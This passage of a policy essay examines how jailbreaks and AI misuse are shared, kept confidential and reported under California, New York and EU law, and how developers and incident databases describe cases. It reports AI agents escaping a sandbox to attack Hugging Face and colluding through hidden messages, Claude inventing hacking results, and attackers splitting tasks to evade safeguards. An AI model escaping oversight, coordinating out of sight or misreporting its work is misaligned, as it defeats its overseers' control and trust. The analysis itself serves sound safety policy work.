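The advisory board then saw revised versions that explained the results more clearly, and heard new evidence about the risks and about how the details could help with monitoring. At the end of March, it voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

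This case shows how difficult it is to create a restricted tier after the dangerous document exists. Reviewers and colleagues had already seen the work, journals were waiting, and each legal question had to be answered while reporters were asking about a pandemic. The case doesn't show that the details were safe. The board changed its advice partly because the papers and the evidence changed, and a third of the voting members still objected to full publication of Fouchier's paper.

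Tiered access should be easier for most jailbreaks than for the H5N1 research. A developer's own staff fix the models on its servers, so a coordinator doesn't have to judge the credentials of laboratories around the world. The details of the jailbreak may also lose most of their usefulness within a few weeks, once the fix is in place. A jailbreak that produces new and accurate advice on a pathogen is more like the H5N1 case, because the advice stays dangerous after the developer fixes the model. Foreign health agencies might have good reason to see that advice, and a coordinator would again need to know whether the law allowed sharing it with them.

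### Who Glasswing partners could warn

A restricted tier can also keep information from people who need it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which has about 50 partners, originally required them to keep what they found with Mythos inside the programme. Under that rule, if a partner bank found a serious flaw in software that hundreds of smaller banks outside the programme also used, it couldn't warn them, even though they needed the warning at least as much.

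In May 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. Quartz, drawing on reports by Reuters and the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic changed its terms to let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers, industry groups or the public at their own discretion, provided they follow responsible disclosure. Anthropic seems to have begun telling partners about the change the week before Gottheimer's letter, so the letter alone probably didn't cause it.

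The original rule had a better justification than the criticism suggests. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their participation became known. Both worries are reasonable, but neither requires a ban on warnings. A partner can report a flaw to the software's maintainer without revealing how it found the flaw, and the maintainer can tell users to update without publishing an exploit.

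The revised terms let each partner decide, so a partner with an urgent warning doesn't have to wait for Anthropic. This also brings back a version of the unilateralist's curse, since the partner most willing to publish decides for everyone who has found the same flaw. The disclosure rules limit this risk, since they still require partners to allow time for patches and avoid releasing details that attackers could use.

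For jailbreaks, a similar rule would let any recipient pass on a warning but not the prompt. The warning could read, "A universal jailbreak affects several models; contact the coordinator for a test." An outsider could act on this, while attackers would learn little from it.

### Leaks

Any restricted tier may leak, and a leaked prompt works as well as a published one. Even experienced security teams make mistakes. In October 2026, Hackaday reported that details of one software flaw had reached a public discussion site a day early, and that a batch of Linux flaws had gone to a public mailing list instead of the private one. The security company Akamai said that after the first leak, a researcher published a reconstruction before there was a patch, and attackers began trying to use it before most administrators knew about the flaw.

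A clear explanation of the technique can also do damage if it leaks, which is why the rent-fraud example withholds it from most readers.

Keeping the inner group small can greatly reduce the chance of a leak. Suppose each person who sees a prompt has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it. If 30 people see it, the chance of at least one leak is about 14%. If 300 people see it, the chance is about 78%. The prompt would probably leak from the larger group even if its members were all trustworthy by ordinary standards. The assumption of independence is crude, because people in the same company share computers and one break-in can expose everything they hold.

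That last problem is largest for a central store. Moussouris called a collection of unpatched vulnerabilities "a juicy target for adversaries", who could steal from one database instead of more than a thousand software projects. An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks could reduce this risk by keeping only severity ratings and dates online, storing the prompts on offline machines, and returning them to the affected developers after the fix. Repeated testing would be slower but still possible.

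A coordinator could also make leaks traceable by giving each recipient different examples of the same technique. If one of those examples appears on a forum, the coordinator knows whose copy it was. Peng and colleagues' method of generating similar attempts could probably produce these examples with little effort. Tracing wouldn't identify someone who paraphrased the example, but most people who leak a document don't rewrite it first.

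Leaks are still too likely to ignore. But if the restricted details stay private for three weeks before leaking, most of the companies may have had time to fix their models.

### Developers outside the group

The Forum's agreement began with six American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A jailbreak that works on their models might also work on models from Mistral in France, Moonshot in China or a small start-up. The agreement doesn't share information with those developers, so a member would have to tell them about the jailbreak separately.

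People who don't get early notice of a flaw can end up worse off than if nobody had received it. In 2014, a handful of companies learned in advance about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. According to Hackaday's account of Akamai's complaint, those companies then advertised that they were already safe, while the maintainers of Linux distributions were caught unprepared. A large AI company with early notice of a jailbreak could do the same, and a customer comparing its model with a smaller company's would see only that the larger company had fixed the jailbreak first.

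There are reasons to be selective about which developers receive a report. A tiny developer may have nobody who can handle a dangerous report safely, and an attacker could set up a fake company to get on the mailing list. A government may also worry that a rival state will see any report sent to that state's companies. But people in every country can use these models, so leaving a foreign model vulnerable can also harm people at home.

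The Forum said in February 2026 that it intended to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, which may not include small developers. Small developers could benefit from a lower tier that requires less trust, in which a coordinator might test their models and send back the results with general advice. A large developer could also let them use a classifier it had trained on the examples. Attackers who get hold of a classifier can practise against it, but the large developer could reduce that risk by providing access only over the internet and limiting the number of queries.

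Gold Eagle has a similar boundary. Moussouris pointed out that its attempt to prevent duplicated scanning "only works on the people inside the tent", and Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, expected most finders to go to a software maintainer first. Several industry groups have started their own coordination projects, including Chainguard's Athena and the Linux Foundation's Akrites. With several coordinators, a developer can miss a warning while everyone involved believes somebody else has sent it. Lorenc imagines a flowchart showing whom to tell in what order. O'Brien and colleagues make a compatible suggestion, to treat a central coordinator as the minimum and allow other channels alongside it.

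### Control by members

A group of companies that shares information in private also decides what outsiders learn. Its members could use the information-hazard label to hide embarrassing failures. They could also admit new members slowly, since a competitor that doesn't get warnings is weaker.

The Forum's agreement is hard to check for this kind of problem. A commenter in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full text isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The Forum publishes the permitted uses but not what happens to a member that goes beyond them, or that takes other firms' jailbreaks and never contributes any.

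The Forum also argues that sharing information with other firms shouldn't trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because firms would then share less. This is plausible, since an engineer who has to call a lawyer before warning a counterpart at another company will send fewer warnings. But the argument supports only a rule that sharing doesn't create a duty to report. If an incident is serious enough that the law would require a report anyway, telling other firms about it shouldn't remove that requirement. The Forum itself treats sharing and reporting as separate tools with different purposes.

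Government control would replace this problem with another. Under the June order, the Treasury has to consult the head of the National Security Agency about the clearinghouse. That agency defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer that some flaws stay unfixed. Researchers who suspect this may send their reports elsewhere. Moussouris argued that vulnerability coordination depends on trust and that the Treasury lacks the necessary relationships and experience.

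A sharing body could answer much of this criticism without revealing any prompts. It could publish its rules and admission criteria, along with how many reports it receives, how many companies it warns and how many days fixes take. Someone outside the member companies could inspect a random sample of withheld reports and say publicly whether the reasons for withholding them were sound. Some of the figures might embarrass the members, but an attacker would learn very little from averages for the previous year.

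## What reporting laws require and keep confidential

Developers who share jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum or send software flaws to Gold Eagle do so voluntarily. California, New York and the European Union legally require some reports, but none requires a developer to report a jailbreak merely because somebody has found one. With one exception, the duty to report begins only after serious harm, and California and New York set that threshold very high.

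| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer report a jailbreak? | No | No | No | No |
| Must it report misuse? | Only in a few catastrophic cases | Same as California | If it leads to serious harm | If it leads to serious harm |
| Who receives the report? | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | National authority or the EU's AI Office | AI Office |
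| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days at most | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| What may the public see? | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2028 | No summary required | No summary required |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

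- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this causes death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

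The last of these is the exception that requires no harm. It doesn't cover an ordinary jailbreak, in which the model isn't deceiving anybody.

Developers would usually have to report misuse only if it counted as a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". A developer could therefore argue that it doesn't have to report a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage if a criminal personally directed the jailbroken model, because the criminal was overseeing it.

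The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). This exclusion resembles the capability gain score in the jailbreak rating scales, but it usefully prevents a developer from excusing its model's answer by showing that a competitor's model gives the same one.

The report can be very short. The state's form asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. An attacker would learn little from such a report, but it would also be of little help to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident.

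These reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request state documents. The legislature exempted them on the grounds that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The state may pass them to the governor, legislators, state agencies and the federal government. SB 53 does not provide for sending them to other developers, whose models may have the same weakness.

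From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. The report must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. SB 53 doesn't expressly require publication, but the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the annual report with a space for a web link, so the public will probably see it. So few companies train models this large that anonymity may be difficult. If there is only one incident in a year, its month and type might be enough to identify the developer.

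### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, contained in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, define a critical safety incident as SB 53 does, so they leave out the same jailbreaks and most of the same misuse.

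The main difference is that a developer has 72 hours to report an incident after it determines that one has occurred, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. It may correct the report later, and will often need to after so short an investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

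A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the reports. They are exempt from New York's freedom of information law, even if the office passes them to another government body. From 1 January 2028, the office must also produce an anonymised annual report. The report may include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of these models, so it could discuss a worrying pattern of jailbreaks even if none had caused a reportable incident.

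California and New York can both let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own. New York would still require a copy of each report, but California would not, so California's annual summary could miss incidents that developers reported only to the federal government.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. The first applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. Under the European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), a provider must tell the authorities in the country where a serious incident occurred once it has established that its system probably played a part, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident at the latest. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to:

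- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to require a report, which is a far lower threshold than California's. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and a general-purpose chatbot isn't normally one, so it wouldn't cover most misuse of chatbots.

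The EU's Digital Omnibus law amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply, because they include the test for whether a system is high-risk. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the AI Office, part of the European Commission, will receive the reports for systems it alone supervises, including those built on the provider's own general-purpose model.

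The second duty matters more for jailbreaks. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the Omnibus didn't defer the duties on general-purpose models. If somebody jailbroke such a model and used its advice to kill one person, the provider would probably have to report the incident.

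Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to meet this duty. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, a company that signs the Code reports an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the harm, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action.

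These reports should be much more useful than California's short statement, but also more dangerous if they leak, because the chain of events in a misuse case may include the attack. Article 78 of the Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, partly to protect trade secrets and public security. It also lets them share information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, so an American agency might learn from EU authorities about an incident that American law didn't require anyone to report.

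From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must be able to correct "observed or reported misuse". A developer doesn't have to tell anyone about a jailbreak that produces such images, but it could breach the ban by ignoring a private report of one.

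### From a jailbreak to a reportable incident

The cases below are invented, and the answers are my reading of the definitions. The EU column assumes a general-purpose model with systemic risk.

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher finds a universal jailbreak and tells the developer | No report | No report |
| Somebody posts it publicly, and thousands of people try it | No report | No report |
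| A fraudster uses it to steal rent from eleven tenants | No report | Probably no report |
| A group uses it to make a chemical weapon that kills 20 people | Probably no report | Report |
| The same weapon kills 60 people | Report | Report |

Early warning would be most useful for the first two events, since developers could still fix their models before anyone got hurt. By the last two, the police and newspapers would know about the attack anyway, although they might not know that AI had played a part.

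A jailbreak prompted the export controls on Claude Fable 5, but SB 53 probably didn't require Anthropic to report the jailbreak, because nobody has described any injury or billion-dollar loss from it.

California also lets staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents tell the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can do so before any harm has happened. A safety engineer whose employer refused to fix a jailbreak that let users get expert help with a biological weapon might qualify.

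China's rules are broader in that providers of generative AI must report misuse by users to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the aim is mainly to control unlawful content, and a duty to report users for what they write would be a poor model for countries that protect free speech.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability. For the tests, OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the agents in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. The agents found a previously unknown flaw, used it to escape, and attacked Hugging Face.

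Nobody appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse by a user. But an account of the break-in could still help a human attacker, so the incident is a good test of the reporting laws.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined the case for the Institute for Law & AI. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under SB 53, the RAISE Act (which was not yet in force) or a similar Illinois law. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injury or enormous losses, so only the one about deception could apply. It has three parts, and an incident must satisfy all of them:

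- *Deceptive techniques against the developer.* The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may simply have used every means available to complete the task, without hiding anything.
- *Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.* This was arguably met, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena think this would be the hardest part to satisfy, since nobody was hurt and the financial losses were limited.

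They object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive until someone investigates, and incident reports are supposed to prompt that investigation.

In August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These findings strengthen the case that the agents subverted OpenAI's controls, though communicating without permission isn't necessarily deception. The findings also don't settle the question of catastrophic risk.

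OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was faster and fuller than SB 53 would have required. OpenAI says it identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, so SB 53's 15-day limit would have expired on 4 August. It made its first public statement on 21 July and published a technical report in August. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, which would have made it awkward for OpenAI to stay silent. A developer whose agents broke into a company that didn't notice would face much less pressure to disclose it.

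Arnold and Llerena's July article lists questions that a short statutory report would not have answered: how hard it was to escape the sandbox, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. A detailed answer to the first could be an information hazard because it might describe a flaw that other companies' sandboxes share. The other two answers would help outsiders judge OpenAI's precautions and would be almost useless to an attacker.

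### Whether confidentiality produces better reports

People who favour confidentiality argue that companies write less in reports they expect the public to read. Arnold and Llerena, who want much broader reporting, accept part of this. They point out that under a voluntary system, a company that explains its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. They suggest that laws let companies anonymise and combine some reports, and include a commitment to protect trade secrets.

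Aviation is the best evidence for this view, since NASA's confidential system attracts so many reports, but the FAA also promises not to use those reports for enforcement. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but doesn't bar the attorney general from using them, and the attorney general can seek a fine if a report shows that a large developer broke its own published safety rules. SB 53 also doesn't make the reports privileged in court, whereas American law does give that protection to hospitals' patient safety material, so a cautious company lawyer would probably still advise writing as little as possible.

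There is also evidence that people will report incidents even when the reports are made public. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, and the FAA's database of these collisions is public. This is weak evidence about AI, because a wildlife collision is much less embarrassing than losing control of a model, and a report of one contains nothing a hostile reader could copy.

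The opposing argument is that confidentiality leaves people exposed to dangers that the government knows about. Under the state laws, companies that build products on a vulnerable model have no right to see the report, nor do rival developers or victims. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and the public. They also credit outside experts, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors, with asking many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach. The experts could ask those questions only because they had heard about the breach, though this is a single case described by advocates of disclosure.

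Outsiders can also notice incidents that a company misses. Wei and Heim cite a study of an emergency department where staff identified most new incidents, but patients and their families reported some that the staff had not. California and New York let members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the offices that receive these reports have to review only those from developers and may ignore the rest.

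The two state laws contain a rule that could reconcile some of these interests. When a developer removes sensitive material from the safety documents it must publish, it has to describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The rule doesn't apply to confidential incident reports. If it did, a developer could publish the date of an incident, the harm and the response time, and state that it had withheld the method because other models were still vulnerable.

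## What companies and public databases publish about misuse

Reporting laws cover little misuse and keep most reports confidential, so the public relies on developers that choose to describe misuse, on journalists, and on databases that collect their articles. OpenAI has published misuse reports since February 2024, and Anthropic and Google have each published several. But in late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no such report from Meta about its frontier models, and xAI had not said whether it would publish any.

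### How the companies' reports compare

The reports vary in scope. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers one campaign by hackers it calls GTG-1002. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two attempts to sway public opinion. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, surveys three months of activity by many groups.

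| | Anthropic, November 2025 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Google, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Hackers it believes the Chinese state sponsored | Two clusters of accounts, probably in China | Government-backed groups, criminals and private companies |
| Target | About 30 organisations, unnamed | American public opinion, and Chinese dissidents it names | Various, including Google's own models |
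| Class of technique | Break-ins carried out largely by an AI agent | Comments and cartoons posted by fake personas | Research on targets, phishing, malware and model extraction |
| Indicators of compromise | None published | No list, but screenshots of posts | Available to registered users |
| Response | Banned accounts, warned victims and authorities, improved its classifiers | Banned accounts | Disabled accounts, strengthened its controls and models |

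The detail about registered users comes from iAfrica. Registration is a light form of tiered access because Google learns who is asking. An attacker could presumably register too.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published the prompts in these reports. Anthropic says in general terms that the hackers used a cover story and split the attack into tasks that looked innocent. OpenAI paraphrases its users' requests, such as one for comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. That paraphrase is almost harmless because anybody can ask for a comic strip. Anthropic's description is a little more sensitive because it describes a method that got past a safeguard.

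The two companies also reveal little about how they caught these users. Anthropic says that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the accounts. A developer can reasonably stay vague about signals and still safely say what kind of detection worked. In a later report, Anthropic says that one investigation began when its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, and another began with a tip from an outside group investigating Russian propaganda.

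One company's report may cover only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different AI models at different stages. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* also draws on evidence from victims, through Mandiant's work responding to break-ins.

In July 2026, Microsoft described a method it called CaptiveCrunch, which steals data and delivers malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic reported that a Russian espionage group using this method had also used Claude throughout its operations. Hotels and likely targets learn more from both reports than from either alone, but an imitator might too.

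### What Anthropic disclosed about GTG-1002

Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude Code, its programming agent, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it worked out how far the hackers had got. They had targeted technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a handful of them. Anthropic published its account two months later.

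The account divides the campaign into six phases, from choosing targets to documenting what the hackers had stolen. It explains which decisions people kept for themselves, such as whether to use stolen passwords. In one of its two examples with timings, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. The human share of the total time was between 1% and 14%.

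That roughly matches Anthropic's estimate that people did 10 to 20% of the work in the campaign, although time and effort aren't the same thing. The example also leaves out the software that the hackers had to write before Claude could do anything. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system. He estimated that the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

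Anthropic admitted that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Disclosing this helps the public by correcting the impression that Claude can hack automatically without mistakes, and it tells attackers little that they wouldn't notice themselves.

Anthropic left out the victims' names, the prompts, the indicators of compromise and most of its evidence that the Chinese state was involved. It said the hackers relied mainly on ordinary open-source security tools but didn't name the tools.

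### The complaint that nobody could use or check it

The report annoyed security researchers. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf, that existing products already detect them, and that the report gave defenders nothing to act on. djnn, a specialist quoted in The Stack, said that a threat report should help other people find the same attack on their own networks. Such a report would normally list web addresses, file signatures and the tools involved.

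The critics also had no way to check Anthropic's claims. SC Media noted that Anthropic hadn't shown how it attributed the attack to China, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed it. BleepingComputer said Anthropic didn't answer its requests for technical information. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary of the campaign, which had said Claude made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. Without the logs, outsiders couldn't tell whether other figures were also wrong.

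Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements. He said, "it's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public."

This works well for the companies that received the indicators, but it doesn't help a small chemical manufacturer that has no agreement with Anthropic and wants to know whether the same hackers have attacked it. Anthropic warned the victims it knew about, but it could see only what the hackers did with Claude.

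Secrecy about indicators is also harder to justify than secrecy about prompts, because nobody can learn how to attack a company from an address that the hackers used. The hackers presumably knew that Anthropic had caught them, since it had banned their accounts and then published a report, so the usual worry about alerting them applies less here. Investigators might still have been watching some of the hackers' machines, which would be a good reason to wait, but Klein didn't give that reason to CyberScoop.

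But if Beaumont was right that existing products already detected these techniques, public indicators would have helped defenders less than the complaint suggests. His objection seems strongest against Anthropic's claim that the campaign was a fundamental change.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had to step in, and where the model had made things up. She also wanted prompts and code samples. Anthropic could have answered most of her questions with numbers, such as the share of stolen passwords that turned out to be false. Such figures would have been nearly useless to an attacker. The prompts could have been more useful, because they might have worked again on Claude or on another company's model.

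### Ways to make a report checkable

Publishing indicators helps outsiders check a claim as well as act on it, because they can search their own records for the same addresses. A report can also cite evidence that others hold. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links accounts the company banned to two groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. At least one ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

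Volexity had concluded that one of these groups was using language models, based on its behavior, including some nonsensical decisions. According to The Stack, Volexity's report included indicators. Two companies therefore reached the same conclusion from different kinds of evidence, and neither needed to publish a working prompt. They may have compared notes, so readers can't treat the accounts as fully independent, but having both is much better than having to trust one developer.

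When no other company has evidence, an outside investigator could examine the logs with the developer's permission, as METR did after the Hugging Face breach. The investigator could confirm the figures without publishing the conversations.

### Anthropic's report of September 2026

Ten months after the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic published much more in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes cases from roughly the previous eight months, many with their own section of indicators. The 2026 report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to WDBO.

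The clearest example of selective disclosure is Anthropic's report on a network of over 20 dating apps run by a studio in China. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas held conversations with at least 25,000 people, who thought the service was fully human. Anthropic published the studio's web addresses, a network address and the names of the apps. It sent Apple and Google details of how the apps got through app-store review, although it also described some of these tricks in the report. This division is sensible in principle, since users need to recognise the apps and only the stores can improve their review process.

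Anthropic took more care in five cases involving biology. It says it withheld the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques, partly because the people involved were working scientists who may have meant no harm. This protects the scientists' reputations and safety, a separate aim from keeping a method away from attackers. But the report names the virus in one case and the type of virus in others, so Anthropic withheld less than its statement suggests.

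Anthropic was fairly open about its own failures. It reported that a biology platform regained access within days of a ban, and that its classifier largely let two projects on toxins proceed because it wasn't designed to stop them. The second admission is a small attention hazard because it shows where a safeguard ends. But officials deciding whether classifiers are enough need that information, and Anthropic used the cases to argue for giving advanced biology capabilities only to trusted users.

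Indicators may also be losing some of their value. The Russian group mentioned above had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it. A published file signature for such a group's malware could be out of date within hours. Attackers can also replace domain names and addresses, so defenders would need indicators quickly. A report that arrives two months later may be useful mainly for finding old break-ins.

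More disclosure didn't satisfy everyone. The National (2026) quotes an X user who complained that Anthropic "says more stuff that cannot be verified". One complaint is weak evidence, but indicators from a break-in indeed can't confirm a claim about what a scientist asked Claude.

Anthropic also reports that the way GTG-1002 operated has now spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This is poor evidence that attackers copied the November report, which described that way of operating in some detail. Anthropic doesn't say that any of them had read it, and public software now offers many of the same tools. Researchers at New York University had also built a similar system before the report appeared, according to CyberScoop. The spread does suggest that keeping the general design secret wouldn't have held attackers back for long.

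A developer can avoid some of these difficulties by publishing patterns across many cases. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that the most dangerous users stood out less for their technical skill than for how they organised AI agents to do the work. Defenders can use this finding, which doesn't identify victims or reveal prompts. But a pattern that one company finds in its own bans is even harder to check than a single case, and it covers only the people the company caught.

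### What NBC News withheld

Journalists can test a model themselves instead of waiting for a developer's report. NBC News' *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (2025) describes how reporters used one jailbreak on several OpenAI models to get hundreds of answers about explosives and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They sent their findings to OpenAI, which had invited such reports in August. They then left the prompt out of the published article because OpenAI did not appear to have fixed the problem in several of the models.

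They did publish how often each model failed:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Two open-weight models, oss-20b and oss-120b | Answered 243 of 250 harmful requests (97.2%) |
| o4-mini | Tricked 93% of the time |
| GPT-5-mini | Tricked 49% of the time |
| GPT-5 | Refused all 20 |

NBC also used the jailbreak to ask the latest major versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok a few questions about weapons, and all of them refused.

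These results are an attention hazard, but they were also useful to the public. ChatGPT users might have thought they were talking to GPT-5, but after a certain number of messages ChatGPT switched them to GPT-5-mini, which failed about half the time. OpenAI might have found the problem easier to ignore if NBC had reported only that some chatbots sometimes fail.

GPT-5 refused 20 times in a row, but its true failure rate could still be almost 14% at the 95% confidence level.

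NBC also asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology researcher at Georgetown University, to review ten of the answers about biological weapons. She found that individual steps often seemed correct but appeared to come from different sources and would be unlikely to work together. Rating capability gain requires this kind of evidence, though ten answers from one model is a small sample. NBC reported her conclusion without printing the answers.

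### How the databases recorded it

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from AI, many of them from the press. Its record of the NBC test, *Incident 1238*, has a short description, a list of the models and one article. The database's site hosts a full copy of that article, which includes the failure rates but not the prompt, which NBC never published.

The description does change the story in two ways. It says the reporters used a "publicly documented" jailbreak. NBC said thousands of jailbreaks were public, but it didn't say its own was one of them. A reader of the database might conclude that the prompt is easy to find and go looking for it. The description also mentions "detailed instructions" for weapons but leaves out Batalis's doubts that the instructions would work, so the jailbreak sounds more useful than the article suggests.

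The record's labels don't help much either. A machine classified the risk as one that AI caused unintentionally, although NBC's reporters deliberately got past the safeguards. The record also lists the models as having harmed public safety, although NBC had found a flaw rather than an incident of misuse, and nobody had been hurt.

Its links make the article easy to find but do little to lead readers to similar jailbreaks. The three "similar incidents" concern fake LinkedIn profiles, hacks of Apple's Face ID, and an older model's prejudice against Muslims. This is inconvenient for researchers but mildly reassuring, since the links also give attackers little help in finding other jailbreaks.

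The database is more useful when there are several accounts of an event. Its entry on GTG-1002 gathers 34 reports, including Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), so readers can find objections alongside Anthropic's claims. Most of these reports probably rely on Anthropic's account, so they aren't 34 separate pieces of evidence that the attack happened as Anthropic says.

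The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that also collects news articles, and an AI system writes the summaries. The summary in *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* names the technique and the firm that demonstrated it, and describes the general approach, which is enough for a reader to search for the original research. The OECD cautions that the information in the monitor doesn't represent its official views.

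The OECD lists this demonstration as an incident because the model produced instructions for a petrol bomb. The entry's AI-written explanation classifies producing the instructions as a harm, though it mentions no one using them. Such instructions are easy to find elsewhere, so the model probably gave people almost no new ability to cause harm. A reader who counts entries to see whether AI misuse is growing would count some successful safety tests as harm.

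Neither entry states a rule on hazardous detail. The AI Incident Database has a separate guide for its editors, where such a rule would fit. For now, the NBC record is safer than the OECD entry mainly because NBC's reporters were more careful than the sources the OECD's system summarised.

### Whether to leave out the method

NBC left out its prompt, much as suicide-reporting guidelines ask journalists to leave out the method. This would be hard to make a general rule for AI, because developers need to know the method to fix the flaw, whereas almost no reader of a news story about a suicide needs to know it.

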